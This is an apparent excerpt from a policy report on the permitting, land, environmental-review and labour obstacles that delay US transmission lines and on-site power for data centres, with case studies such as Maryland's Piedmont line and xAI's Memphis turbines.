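A long interstate transmission line can take ten years or more to plan and build, and construction takes only two or three of those years. The builder spends the rest choosing a route, getting approvals, acquiring land, finding customers and lenders, and fighting lawsuits. Shorter lines usually take less time. But a 67-mile line in Maryland, which PJM chose in 2023 partly because of data centres, still has no decision from the state and will probably open about a year and a half late.

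Money from a data centre does little to speed up permits and environmental review. If the 500 MW campus in the earlier examples paid its $400 million tomorrow, the utility would still need the state's approval for a major new line and the right to cross each property on the route. Many of the upgrades that data centres require don't go through federal environmental review, though it gets most of the political attention.

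### From a route to a construction site

| Step | Who decides | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | The builder | Surveys, public meetings, talks with landowners |
| State approval | The commission of each state on the route | Evidence on need, cost and environmental effects; hearings |
| Land rights | Landowners, or a court if they refuse | Negotiation and disputes over compensation |
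| Local permits | Counties and cities, unless state approval overrides them | Zoning, road crossings, drainage |
| Federal permits | The agency responsible for the land, water or wildlife | Environmental review and consultation |
| Lawsuits | State or federal courts | Appeals against any of the decisions above |

States have most of the authority over routes. An interstate line may need approval from every state on its path, and sometimes from local or tribal governments too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Transmission Permitting Reform* (2026). Many states call their approval a certificate of public convenience and necessity. To get one, the builder must show that the line is needed and its route is acceptable.

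Smaller works often don't need a certificate, because many states exempt low-voltage lines and like-for-like replacements. In the earlier example, much of the utility's $320 million of work on existing lines and transformers for the campus might be exempt, though taller towers or a wider strip of land could mean a certificate is required.

The builder usually pays for an easement, which lets it put up towers and wires while the owner keeps the property. If an owner refuses, the builder can use eminent domain, the power to take property rights for a public purpose, and a court sets the compensation. In many states the builder gets that power only once it has the certificate, so it can't compel anyone to sell until late in the process.

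A single state can hold up a line that its neighbours want. Missouri's commission twice rejected Grain Belt Express, a line meant to carry wind power from Kansas to states farther east, before approving it in 2019. West Virginia may similarly hold up the MidAtlantic Resiliency Link, which NextEra plans to build through that state and its neighbours. PJM chose the line in 2023, and West Virginia's regulators were still reviewing it in September 2026, when they refused to postpone the case (Walton, 2026: *West Virginia regulators reject delay in review of NextEra's MARL project*). At a hearing in October, two of the three commissioners questioned whether the line was necessary (The Intermountain, 2026: *PSC questions impacts of grid expansion*).

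Keeping a line within one state removes that risk, but the process can still be slow. In September 2026 New York approved a $3.3 billion, 90-mile project that should improve supply to the New York City area by 2030 (Walton, 2026, *New York regulators approve 90-mile transmission line*). The state's grid operator had chosen it about three years earlier.

### When NEPA applies

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) governs federal agencies' decisions, not construction itself. Before completing a "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment, an agency must study the effects. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains that federal permits often count as such actions. A power line of any length requires no NEPA review if it runs entirely over private land and needs no federal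 permit or money.

The usual triggers for a power line are:

- a route across land that a federal agency manages, such as a national forest
- a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands or streams
- a federal loan or grant
- construction by a federal utility, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority

The amount of federal review a line needs therefore depends heavily on where it runs. The federal government owns much of the West, so a long line there can hardly avoid federal land. In the East, where PJM operates, a line may need federal approval only where it crosses a stream or a wetland. If the damage at each crossing is small, the Corps can often allow the work under a nationwide permit, whose environmental effects it has already reviewed.

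NEPA has three levels of review. Agencies exempt routine actions through categorical exclusions, which account for roughly 95% of their decisions. An environmental assessment examines whether an action's effects are likely to be significant. If they are, the agency writes a longer environmental impact statement and takes public comment on a draft. Fewer than 1% of decisions need an impact statement, but large transmission lines across federal land often do.

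The House Natural Resources Committee (2025) describes NEPA as "purely procedural". An agency can approve a harmful project as long as it has studied the harm properly. Other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, can impose conditions on the project itself. Agencies often carry out those reviews alongside the NEPA review, so people blame NEPA for delays that would remain without it.

### How long NEPA reviews take

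The White House's Council on Environmental Quality examined 1,276 environmental impact statements that agencies completed between 2010 and 2018. The reviews took an average of 4.5 years, with a median of 3.5, from the public notice that opens a review to the final decision. A quarter took less than 2.2 years, and a quarter took more than six. The long reviews pull up the average, so the median is a better guide to a typical project.

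Reviews have since become faster. In 2023 Congress set limits of two years for an impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment, though agencies can extend them. By 2024 the median time to finish an impact statement had fallen to a little over two years. That figure excludes the time between the final statement and the decision, so it isn't fully comparable with the earlier one. Deadlines also encourage agencies to ask for more studies before they issue the opening notice, so official review times leave out some of the work.

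Some reviews still take much longer. The Army Corps of Engineers spent six years reviewing a new route for Enbridge's Line 5 oil pipeline in Wisconsin before it issued a permit, according to MPR News' *New federal law overhauls project permitting* (2026).

Lawsuits can add years. According to a 2025 memo from the House Natural Resources Committee, litigation over an impact statement takes 4.2 years on average. The figure comes from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours permitting reform. The institute studied cases that reached the federal appeals courts, and counted from the agency's decision rather than the start of the suit. Including cases that ended earlier would lower the average. Most projects never face a suit, and a developer can often keep building during one unless a judge orders it to stop.

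### Where the other years go

ACORE, a trade group for renewable-energy companies and their investors, told a Senate committee in written comments that transmission lines between regions can take ten years or more, and that local, state and federal permitting all slow them. Ten years fairly describes the hardest projects but is a poor estimate for an ordinary upgrade near a data centre.

The SunZia transmission line runs about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, much of it over federal land. Its developers applied for a federal right-of-way in 2008 and began construction 15 years later, in 2023. Two federal reviews took up about half of that time. The first lasted from 2009 to early 2015, and the second, for a revised route, took about two years from 2021.

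The other half went mainly to work that NEPA reform would not have changed. The developers had to obtain state approvals, which New Mexico's commission refused in 2018, find buyers for the wind power, raise money and revise the route. The US military's objections to a line near the White Sands Missile Range affected both the first review and the later route change, so the review time includes a dispute between two parts of the federal government.

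Finance and permits also delay each other. Lenders want to see the main approvals before they commit, while regulators want evidence that someone will use and pay for the line. A data centre could give both more confidence by signing a long contract for the capacity, though this would not persuade a landowner to sell.

### The Piedmont line in Maryland

The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a planned 500-kilovolt line through farmland and small towns in Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties. PJM's board chose it in December 2023 and gave the job to PSEG, a New Jersey energy company. The line is a core part of a $5 billion package of grid projects, according to RTO Insider's *PSEG Announces Route for Piedmont Reliability Project Tx Line*. PSEG's share was to cost about $424 million, close to the $400 million of upgrades in the campus example.

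According to The Baltimore Banner, PJM says the region needs the line because data centres and electrification are increasing demand. It has warned of blackouts as soon as the summer of 2027 without this and other new lines. PSEG also cites power plant retirements. Many residents disagree. Joanne Frederick, who leads the opposition group Stop MPRP and owns a farm that once belonged to her great-grandparents, argues that the line serves data centres in northern Virginia. She does not object to data centres themselves, but questions where companies put them and how they get their power (WCBM, 2026, *Baltimore County landowner's family legacy caught in power line court fight*).

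Both accounts can be true, because a line can prevent overloads in Maryland that growth in Virginia helped cause. But then people who live beside the towers get only part of the benefit.

| Stage | PSEG's original plan | Actual or current date |
|---|---|---|
| Application to the state | Early in the third quarter of 2024 | 31 December 2024 |
| State decision | By 31 January 2026, later put back to 31 March 2026 | About 20 July 2027 (target) |
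| Line in service | 1 June 2027 | Late 2028 or early 2029, if approved |

PSEG caused some of the delay. According to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *PSC Sets Schedule for MPRP Case*, the company filed up to six months later than it had indicated, and without the field studies that the state's reviewers needed. For these studies, surveyors had to walk the route to map forests, wetlands and wildlife, but hundreds of landowners would not let them onto their land.

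PSEG needed the surveys to get its certificate, but the landowners argued that it had no right to enter their land until it had the certificate. PSEG sued them in federal court, and in June 2025 a judge ordered them to allow the surveys. An appeals court upheld the order in August 2026, reasoning that PSEG would otherwise have "no viable path" to approval (Condon, 2026, *Surveys for Piedmont power line can continue, appellate court rules*).

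Resistance continued after the order. The judge held one resident in contempt of court for obstructing and threatening surveyors, and ordered her to pay PSEG $2,000. US marshals accompanied surveyors to a few properties. On 4 November 2026, dozens of landowners asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. Their lawyer says PSEG could have asked a state agency to do the surveys, or the legislature to clarify the law, instead of going to federal court.

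The Maryland Public Service Commission first scheduled the final legal briefs for February 2027. In April 2026 the state's Power Plant Research Program, which studies the environmental effects of new power plants and lines, reported that this schedule was untenable without complete data. The commission's *Order on Revised Procedural Schedule* (2026) delayed the deadline for the reviewers' evidence by six months. Hearings will run from 11 to 21 May 2027, and the commission aims to decide within 60 days of the last hearing.

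Construction should take another 15 to 18 months, according to WCBM's *PSEG plans to push back Maryland Piedmont power line completion until 2028*. The line would then open about five years after PJM chose it. Nearly all the delay so far comes from the state case and the dispute over access. The federal lawsuit concerns landowners' rights under Maryland law, and NEPA has not visibly affected the schedule.

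Officials disagree about how dangerous the delay is. PJM has warned that Maryland could face "system collapse and blackouts" as early as June 2027, but the commission is confident that PJM can keep the grid running during the review. PJM has other tools, such as paying old plants to stay open, but customers bear the cost. In March, Carroll County (2026) announced that its commissioners opposed even setting a target date for the decision.

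### Air permits for on-site power

A data centre with its own gas plant can avoid waiting for a power line, but the plant needs an air permit. States and some counties issue most of these permits under the federal Clean Air Act. The permits don't require a NEPA review, because a state permit isn't a federal action and Congress exempted the EPA's decisions under the act.

How long a permit takes depends mainly on how much the plant could pollute. A plant with simple gas turbines generally counts as a major source if it could emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year. A major source needs a permit before construction starts, and the developer must show that it will use the best available pollution controls and that the air nearby will still meet federal standards. The regulator has a year to decide after it receives a complete application, though preparing one can take many months. If the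 developer accepts binding limits that keep emissions below the threshold, it can usually get a simpler permit faster.

The developer of a large plant may spend a year getting permits while it waits for its turbines. But a company can rent small turbines on trailers and have them running within weeks, so the permit can easily become the slowest step.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose not to wait in Memphis, Tennessee. It opened a data centre called Colossus in 2024, before the local grid could supply all the power it wanted, and ran gas turbines there without an air permit. The county health department accepted that the turbines were exempt as temporary equipment because none would stay in one place for more than 364 days.

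| Date | What happened in Memphis |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | xAI starts using gas turbines |
| January 2025 | It applies for a permit for 15 turbines |
| Spring 2025 | Aerial images show 35 turbines on the site, most of them running |
| July 2025 | The county approves the 15 turbines, with a total capacity of 247 MW |

The review took about six months. xAI treated the turbines as temporary, so it had power for roughly a year before the county finished the review. For an AI developer racing its competitors, that year could be worth far more than the turbines cost.

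The risk fell on people living near the site, which is close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood in an area with many other industrial polluters. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, estimated that the 35 turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases help to form smog and can aggravate asthma. The permit limits the 15 approved turbines to 87 tons a year. Per turbine, that is about a sixth to a tenth of the centre's estimate. The estimate assumes heavy use and comes from an opponent, but the gap is large enough to show why the pollution controls in a permit matter.

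xAI used the same approach for a second complex, placing turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state also treated them as temporary. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that turbines like these need permits even for temporary use. Two months later, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 turbines for the site.

At Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, getting permission to power the data centre has taken longer than building it. The Project's air permit was due for a hearing on 14 September 2026, a date that environmental lawyers considered rushed (Bowling, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*). By late October the timetable was still in dispute, and neither the state's Environment Department nor the hearing officer would rule on whether it was realistic (Searchlight New Mexico,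 2026, *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit*). In November the developers joined the state in asking for a later hearing, while finished buildings stood without power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

### The Seven County decision

In May 2025 the US Supreme Court made it harder to overturn a project's approval because of a flaw in its NEPA review. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal agency had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court still rejected it, partly because the agency had not fully examined the extra oil drilling and refining the railway might encourage.

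The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, though three of the eight justices who took part gave narrower reasons. Its ruling changed three aspects of NEPA cases:

- Courts must give agencies substantial deference on how much detail to include and which alternatives to study.
- An agency need not study the effects of separate projects that the one under review might encourage, especially if it has no authority over them.
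- A mistake in the review doesn't automatically cancel the approval. A court should ask whether the agency might have decided differently without the mistake.

Suppose a power line to a data centre crosses a national forest. Before *Seven County*, opponents could argue that the Forest Service had to study pollution from the power plants that would serve the data centre. Now the agency can usually study only the line. That should mean shorter studies and fewer successful lawsuits, although measuring the effect will take years of new cases.

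The decision doesn't remove the duty to carry out a review, and it doesn't affect state certificates, land rights or air permits. Some members of Congress wanted to go further. Under the SPEED Act, a House bill, courts could send a faulty review back to the agency but could not block the project in the meantime, according to a summary from the House Natural Resources Committee.

### What BAAJA changes

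BAAJA deals with both state vetoes and federal review. A separate part of the law requires data centres to pay more for transmission.

Congress had tried before to let FERC bypass the states. A 2005 law let FERC approve lines in congested corridors that the Energy Department had designated, if a state had withheld approval for more than a year, but FERC did not use this power in the two decades that followed. In 2009 an appeals court held that the law did not cover lines a state had rejected. In 2011 another court threw out the first two corridors because the department had not consulted the states properly. Congress rewrote the law in 2021, but the Congressional Research Service found that by April 2026 the department had still not designated a new corridor.

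BAAJA expands federal authority over interstate transmission, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). As the senators introduced it, the bill set criteria that developers could use to seek federal permits and required grid planners to study lines between regions, according to Lala (2026), in *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*. For a qualifying line, one decision could replace several. FERC has approved interstate gas pipelines this way for decades, though many have also faced long lawsuits.

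The law also changes environmental review. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the reforms, describes provisions in the original bill that narrow what NEPA covers, write public comment into the statute and set firm deadlines. Other provisions would make it harder for agencies to obstruct projects for political reasons. This matters because presidents of both parties have blocked energy projects they disliked, and a permit is worth little to a lender if the next administration can cancel it.

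Opponents of an energy project now have 150 days from its approval to sue, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). They previously had six years, which the America First Policy Institute's *Revisiting Judicial Review* gives as the general limit for suits against federal agencies.

That won't save almost six years. Groups that want to stop a line usually sue early, since a judge is unlikely to order finished towers removed, and a suit filed on the last permitted day could still take years to resolve. The main benefit is that the developer and its lenders will know within five months whether they face a challenge, and can start construction with less risk.

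### What remains with the states

The new federal powers mainly cover large lines between states or regions, while most upgrades a single data centre needs are local. A state commission will still decide whether to approve a new 20-mile line to the 500 MW campus. State courts will handle most disputes over land for the line, and the county may have a say over road crossings and zoning.

The Piedmont line lies within one state and one grid region, so it is unlikely to go through the new process. BAAJA could help if PSEG needs a federal wetlands permit, but it doesn't change Maryland's hearing dates or give surveyors access to farms.

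BAAJA also leaves air permitting largely unchanged. The Institute for Progress lists 12 subjects in the original bill, including clean water, endangered species and historic preservation, but the Clean Air Act is not among them. BAAJA could therefore speed up a power line across federal land without shortening the wait for a gas plant beside a data centre.

States can speed up their own processes by requiring field studies before an application counts as complete, and by giving surveyors a clear right of entry, with notice to owners and payment for any damage. Both measures would have addressed the problems that delayed the Piedmont case without reducing the time for public comment. A fixed deadline alone would help less, because a commission that lacks evidence may reject the application.

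### The dispute over shorter reviews

Reformers argue that the current system causes long delays for little benefit. Their best evidence is that federal agencies win roughly four out of five NEPA cases that reach the appeals courts. In those cases, the project waited for years or went ahead while its approval was in doubt, and the court then upheld the agency's decision. The threat of a suit also leads agencies to write far longer studies than most readers need. Pete Wyckoff of Evergreen Action, a climate group, told MPR News that federal permitting has been "a big barrier" to lines for wind and solar power.

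The win rate is less decisive than it looks. If agencies lose a fifth of these cases, a substantial number of reviews had serious faults. Agencies may also do better work because they expect a court to check it. The harm a review prevented is also harder to measure than months of delay.

Environmental groups have split over BAAJA because the same rules apply to clean and dirty projects. Wyckoff accepts that the law could also speed up fossil-fuel infrastructure. Even groups that fought the law consider its transmission reforms vital, according to St. John (2026) in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*. Democrats in Congress were also deeply divided, as Geman (2026) reports in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*.

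The main objection to a 150-day limit is that small communities may struggle to meet it. They may learn of a project late and then need to raise money and hire experts, whereas a national organisation has lawyers who follow every federal decision. Friends of the Earth's *Final Summary and Analysis of Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024* (2024) opposed an earlier bill with the same limit, arguing that weaker review would further harm communities that have long lived with the effects of energy development. In Memphis, the neighbourhoods near Colossus had no permit hearing until the turbines had been running for months, which supports that concern.

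Tribes object most strongly to the changes to the National Historic Preservation Act, which requires agencies to consult them before approving a project that could damage sacred places or burial sites. The Mille Lacs Band of Ojibwe in Minnesota expects the new rules to govern the federal wetlands permit for a nickel mine upstream of its wild rice waters. Kelly Applegate, the band's commissioner of natural resources, called the change "gigantic steps backwards for Indian Country". Reformers answer that BAAJA writes consultation into law. But the bill also gave agencies more control over the outcome and limited court review, according to the Institute for Progress, so tribes could keep the right to be consulted but lose some influence over the result.

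The Tohono O'odham Nation and the San Carlos Apache Tribe sued over the SunZia transmission line's route through Arizona's San Pedro Valley, which they consider a cultural landscape. In 2025 a federal appeals court revived their claim that the government had not consulted them as it had promised, but the builders had already put up much of the line. Permitting reformers can cite the case as an example of a lawsuit filed 15 years into a project. For the tribes, it shows that a right to consultation is worth little if a court enforces it only after construction.

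Landowners have a more immediate interest, since they can lose part of their property. The Maryland case partly supports their demand for time. One woman told the commission that PSEG had failed to notify her about the line beside her land, and the commission let her join the case. It also restored a 28-day period for replying to PSEG's evidence, which the company had wanted to shorten, and added a Saturday hearing in each county. These protections take weeks, but the missing field studies and the fight over access to the land have delayed the project far longer.

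## Do labour rules limit who can do the construction?

Labour rules exclude few firms from grid construction. Most of the rules set pay or working conditions, and any contractor that accepts them can compete for the job. Trade licences and utilities' lists of approved contractors exclude some firms and workers, but the shortage of trained electricians and line workers is probably a bigger obstacle. Data centres worsen the shortage for utilities by outbidding them for some of the same workers.

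| Rule | When it applies to grid works or power plants | Does it exclude firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevailing wage | Federal funding, some energy tax credits, some state laws | No, if they pay the rate |
| Project labour agreement | The owner chooses one, or a law or subsidy requires it | Not formally, but some non-union firms won't bid |
| Apprenticeship requirement | Some energy tax credits and state laws | Only those that can't meet the training terms |
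| Trade licence | Mainly wiring on the customer's side of the connection | Yes |
| Approved-contractor list | Work for a utility | Yes |
| Local-hiring promise | Company pledges and agreements with towns | Rarely |

### Prevailing wages

A prevailing wage is a minimum rate of pay and benefits that a government sets for each trade in an area, usually based on what local workers already earn. The federal Davis-Bacon Act requires prevailing wages on federally funded construction worth more than $2,000, according to the Office of Senator Lee's *Davis-Bacon Repeal Act* (2026), a summary of a bill to repeal the act. The act doesn't apply if the 500 MW campus in the earlier examples pays for its own network upgrades, or if the utility pays and recovers the money from its customers. It would usually apply if a federal grant helped fund the line.

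Federal tax credits extend labour rules to more private construction. The developer of a large battery can normally claim 30% of its investment if it follows wage and apprenticeship rules, but only 6% if it doesn't, a difference of $120 million on a $500 million battery. Gas plants don't qualify for this credit, so these rules don't affect the gas turbines that many data centres plan to install.

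Some states regulate pay for construction work on the grid itself. The New Jersey Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *NJ State Prevailing Wage Act and Regulations* includes prevailing-wage and safety-training rules for construction work on public utilities. The state's main prevailing-wage law takes its rates from union contracts, so non-union firms must match union pay on the work that law covers, but they don't have to sign a union contract.

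If labour makes up a quarter of the $400 million cost of the campus's upgrades, a wage rule that raises pay by 20% would add $20 million, or about $2.4 million a year at the 12% annual rate used earlier. The actual increase could be smaller, because better pay may attract more productive workers.

Studies of other kinds of construction disagree about how much prevailing-wage rules raise costs. *The Effects of Prevailing Wage Requirements on the Cost of Low-Income Housing* (Dunn, Quigley and Rosenthal, 2005) examined 205 subsidised projects in California and estimated that the rules raised costs by 9% to 37%. *State Prevailing Wage Laws and School Construction Costs* (Azari-Rad, Philips and Prus, 2003) found no significant effect on the cost of building schools. Neither result transfers easily to transmission, where equipment accounts for much of the cost and many crews already earn union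 rates.

### New conditions for data centres

Most recent state laws apply to the data centre itself, not the utility's upgrades. Minnesota's 2025 law exempts servers and related equipment from sales tax at sites where companies invest at least $250 million within five years. In return, the people who build the site "must be paid the prevailing wage rate for the work", under the Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 12--H.F.No. 16*. The state can't certify a site for the exemption until the company confirms that it has complied.

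The exemption gives companies a strong reason to accept the wage rule. At Minnesota's 6.875% sales tax, a company that buys $5 billion of servers saves about $344 million. Route Fifty's *Minnesota lawmakers extend tax breaks for Big Tech data centers* (2025) reports that the wage rule ensures unionised companies will do much of the construction. The rule stops their competitors from winning the work by paying lower wages, though the law doesn't reserve the work for unionised companies.

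The exemption also covers a substation the company owns and uses only for its data centre, so the wage rule may apply to some electrical work, but it doesn't apply to a line the utility rebuilds 20 miles away.

New Jersey's law of January 2026 does more to exclude firms. According to BillTrack50's *S4928* (2025), the law requires prevailing wages on data-centre projects with an electrical capacity of 250 kilowatts or more. Contractors must also register with the state, carry insurance and performance bonds, and have a good safety record. A new firm with no record, or one that can't get a bond, could struggle to qualify. For sites of 25 MW or more, the law allows project labour agreements if they would benefit the community.

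California offers faster court review instead of a tax break. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 887 and six other data-centre bills on 21 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026). Before SB 887 passed, the law firm Manatt analysed a version that required developers seeking the faster review to have a project labour agreement and pay prevailing wages. Manatt's *SB 887 Would Curb CEQA Exemptions for Data Centers* suggests these terms might be easier to meet than the bill's energy requirements.

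California already had a similar arrangement for power projects. Developers of certain energy facilities can seek a single state permit if they meet conditions that include paying prevailing wages and using a "skilled and trained workforce", according to a California Senate analysis. These conditions can apply to a power plant that serves a data centre, but a developer that dislikes them can apply for local permits instead.

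A Michigan bill would stop the state commission from approving a special electricity contract or price for a data centre unless the project paid prevailing wages, trained apprentices and used a union agreement, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The bill went to a Senate committee in June (MichiganVotes, *2026 Senate Bill 1048*, 2026). If it passed, a labour dispute could delay the contract that protects other customers from stranded costs.

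These conditions also help lawmakers win votes. Plautz (2026), in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, reports that unions helped defeat data-centre regulations in Illinois and Pennsylvania this year. In Colorado, a sponsor added tax breaks to win unions over, but they still opposed the bill and she withdrew it. Plautz also reports that New Jersey bills to impose energy or cost requirements have little chance without labour's support. Lawmakers may therefore need to include a wage rule to pass a law that makes data centres pay for the grid.

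At the federal level, the building-trades federation NABTU (2026) has backed Senator Chris Van Hollen's Power for the People Act, which combines labour standards with requirements that data centres cover additional power costs.

### Project labour agreements

A project labour agreement is a contract with unions that sets pay, benefits and working rules for a construction project before hiring begins. It also includes a procedure for resolving disputes and usually bans strikes. A utility or data-centre company can choose to use one, and governments sometimes require one on public or subsidised work.

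Non-union firms can usually bid, but they may have to hire through a union and pay into its benefit funds. Many object to assigning their regular crews to other jobs, or to paying for union benefits on top of their own. Plautz reports that just under 11% of US construction workers belong to unions, so an agreement that deterred non-union firms could exclude much of the workforce.

Unions argue that project labour agreements give an owner access to trained workers from a wide area and prevent stoppages that could delay an expensive project. The Economic Policy Institute's *Project labor agreements on federal construction projects will benefit nearly 200,000 workers* adds that owners can use them to train apprentices and recruit local people. It cites an estimate that four agreements would save New York City about $300 million on $5.3 billion of work.

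The studies differ in what they measured as well as in their results.

| Projects studied | Comparison | Result with an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois state buildings, 2017–2023 | 2,574 bids on 773 projects | 14% more bids |
| Port of Seattle, 2016–2023 | 23 projects with agreements, 72 without | 4.3 bids on average instead of 3.7; not statistically significant |
| California community colleges | Number of bidders | No significant effect |
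| New England schools | 10 projects with agreements, 98 without | No significant effect on final cost |
| Los Angeles housing for homeless people | Construction cost | 14.5% higher |
| Connecticut schools | Construction cost | 19.8% higher |

The Illinois Economic Policy Institute and the University of Illinois produced the largest study. A 14% increase in the number of bidders would raise it from five to 5.7. Each additional bid made a contract 6% more likely to cost less than the engineers' estimate, according to MCAA's *New Study Shows Project Labor Agreements Increase Bid Competition and Control Costs* (2025). A summary by Every Texan (2025) wrongly suggests that the price fell by 6%.

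WJBC's *New report finds project labor agreements lower costs, boost competition in Illinois* notes that the institute's board has close ties to organised labour. The institute's Seattle study, *The Impacts of Project Labor Agreements on Competition, Costs, Apprenticeships, and Diversity* (2024), also credits the agreements with increasing apprenticeship training.

Other research finds little effect. A review by ICERES (2022) describes Philips and Waitzman's 2021 study of California colleges as the only peer-reviewed work on agreements and bidding at the time. The New England result, reported in *Productivity Enhancement*, is weaker evidence that agreements are harmless, because only ten schools were built under an agreement and the researchers could easily have missed a moderate increase in cost.

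The strongest evidence of higher costs comes from a 2021 study of Los Angeles housing by RAND, an independent research organisation. It found that the city could have built about 800 more homes without the extra cost of the project labour agreement, according to The Truth About PLAs' *Research on Government-Mandated Project Labor Agreements* (2012), a page that opponents of mandatory agreements have kept updating. The agreement covered only buildings with at least 65 homes, and many developers planned buildings just below that size, which suggests they expected it to be expensive.

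Build America Local's *Government-Mandated PLAs*, another page by opponents of these agreements, cites a RAND finding that projects with agreements took 27% longer to complete. The page is also the source of the Connecticut figure.

Part of the disagreement may arise because public agencies often choose these agreements for large and complicated jobs, which cost more and take longer anyway. Researchers can adjust for a project's size and location, but less easily for difficulties that only the owner knew about. Requiring an agreement also differs from letting an owner choose one where it suits the job.

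None of these studies covers transmission lines. If an agreement raised the cost of the campus's upgrades by RAND's figure of 14.5%, the increase would be $58 million, or about $7 million a year. Under average pricing, other customers would pay 95% of that. A data-centre company might be willing to pay more for protection against a strike, but households should not have to pay for that choice.

### Apprenticeships, licences and approved lists

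An apprenticeship rule requires contractors to train people on the job. Under the federal energy tax credits, apprentices must generally work 15% of the construction hours. A contractor that requests apprentices from a registered programme and can't get them may still qualify, so the rule seldom prevents a firm from working.

Minnesota applies a related condition to small solar plants. A plant of 100 kilowatts or more can't count towards the state's requirement for local solar power unless its builders earned prevailing wages and their employer took part in a registered apprenticeship programme.

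Apprentice ratios can limit how fast the workforce grows. Suppose a state allows one apprentice for every three qualified workers. An area with 900 qualified electricians can train 300 apprentices at a time. If an apprenticeship lasts four years and nobody drops out, about 75 qualify each year. A ratio of one to one would allow 225. But looser limits would help only if employers wanted more apprentices and had enough experienced people to supervise them safely.

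Unions argue that strict training standards prevent accidents and that good wages keep people in the trade after they qualify. Contractors that compete on price have less reason to train workers who may leave for a rival. Non-union contractors reply that they run apprenticeship programmes too, and that rules designed for union programmes can stop them from expanding. Both arguments have merit. A requirement to fund training would address much of the non-union contractors' objection if it were open to any programme that meets the same standard.

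Trade licences are a clearer legal barrier. Texas licenses electricians statewide, while Pennsylvania leaves licensing to its towns and cities. An electrician who moves for a job may need a new licence unless the two places recognise each other's. But licensing laws often exempt work on a utility's own lines and substations, so they affect the wiring inside a data centre more than grid upgrades.

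For the upgrades, the utility's list of approved contractors matters more. Before hiring a firm, a utility normally checks its safety record, insurance and experience with high-voltage equipment. An unlisted contractor can't do the work, even if it has the right licences and enough workers. The checks have a sound purpose, but an investor-owned utility usually has wide freedom to decide which firms pass.

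This could make an option to build less useful to large loads. If the utility let the campus manage construction but insisted on its own list of approved contractors, the campus would have to hire from the same busy firms. US regulators could require utilities to publish their approval standards and decide on contractors' applications within a fixed time, or to accept independent accreditation like Great Britain's.

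Local-hiring promises rarely exclude anyone, and the one in the White House pledge sets no numerical target. Before passing a 2026 data-centre bill, Maryland lawmakers removed a requirement to use local workers as far as possible, MultiState reports. In guidance issued in August 2026, New Jersey instead advised towns to negotiate for investment in training. A strict local-hiring rule could delay specialised grid work, because a rural county may have very few people qualified to do it.

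### A shortage of trained workers

The United States had about 819,000 electricians in 2024, with median pay of roughly $62,000 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It had around 125,000 power-line workers, with median pay of about $93,000. The bureau expected about 81,000 openings a year for electricians over the following decade, mostly to replace people who retire or change jobs. This forecast doesn't show how many jobs are vacant now.

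Estimates of the current shortage are less precise. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group that opposes mandatory labour agreements, says the construction industry needs another 349,000 workers in 2026. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) points out that this figure covers all US construction. It therefore doesn't measure how many line workers a utility lacks.

Still, the workforce shows clear signs of strain. Union electricians have plenty of work and overtime, as Hsu (2026) reports in *Union electricians welcome data center boom*. A lack of skilled labour threatens even projects backed by large technology companies, according to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

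More money can move workers between sites quickly, but training new ones takes years. Electricians usually spend four or five years as apprentices, and line workers three or four. Apprentices do useful work, but they need supervision. The two trades also train separately, so a utility can't simply send a building electrician to repair a high-voltage line.

Repealing a wage or licensing rule might let existing workers take more jobs, but it wouldn't add many qualified workers straight away. Pay rules may not affect costs at the busiest sites. Voltgrid News cites a CNBC report that electricians in Abilene, Texas, are leaving for data-centre sites that pay at least three times as much. A minimum wage based on the old local rate wouldn't raise labour costs at those sites.

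Immigration enforcement may also reduce the supply of workers. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 28% of construction firms said enforcement had affected them directly or indirectly in the previous six months. In September 2025, federal agents detained about 475 people at a Hyundai and LG battery-plant site in Georgia, and Hyundai's chief executive expected this to delay the plant by at least two to three months.

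Neither example shows how much enforcement affects grid works. Immigrants make up a smaller share of electricians than of trades such as roofing and drywall, so enforcement may slow a data centre's building work more than a utility's line work. A raid could still delay a power project that relies on foreign specialists to install its equipment.

### Competition between data centres and utilities

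Data centres compete with utilities most directly for substation technicians, electrical engineers and people who maintain control systems. The staffing firm Kelly Services advises data-centre employers to recruit from utilities' grid operations (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). *People are critical infrastructure, too* (Hirniak, 2026) warns utilities that they could lose workers to technology companies. Hirniak runs a staffing business and so benefits when employers spend more on recruitment, but technology companies can afford to pay more than utilities.

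A data-centre operator can afford to raise pay sharply if doing so lets it open a few months earlier. A utility that raises pay has to persuade its regulator that customers should cover the cost. If the utility doesn't match the operator's pay, it may lose the workers it needs to connect the data centre to the grid.

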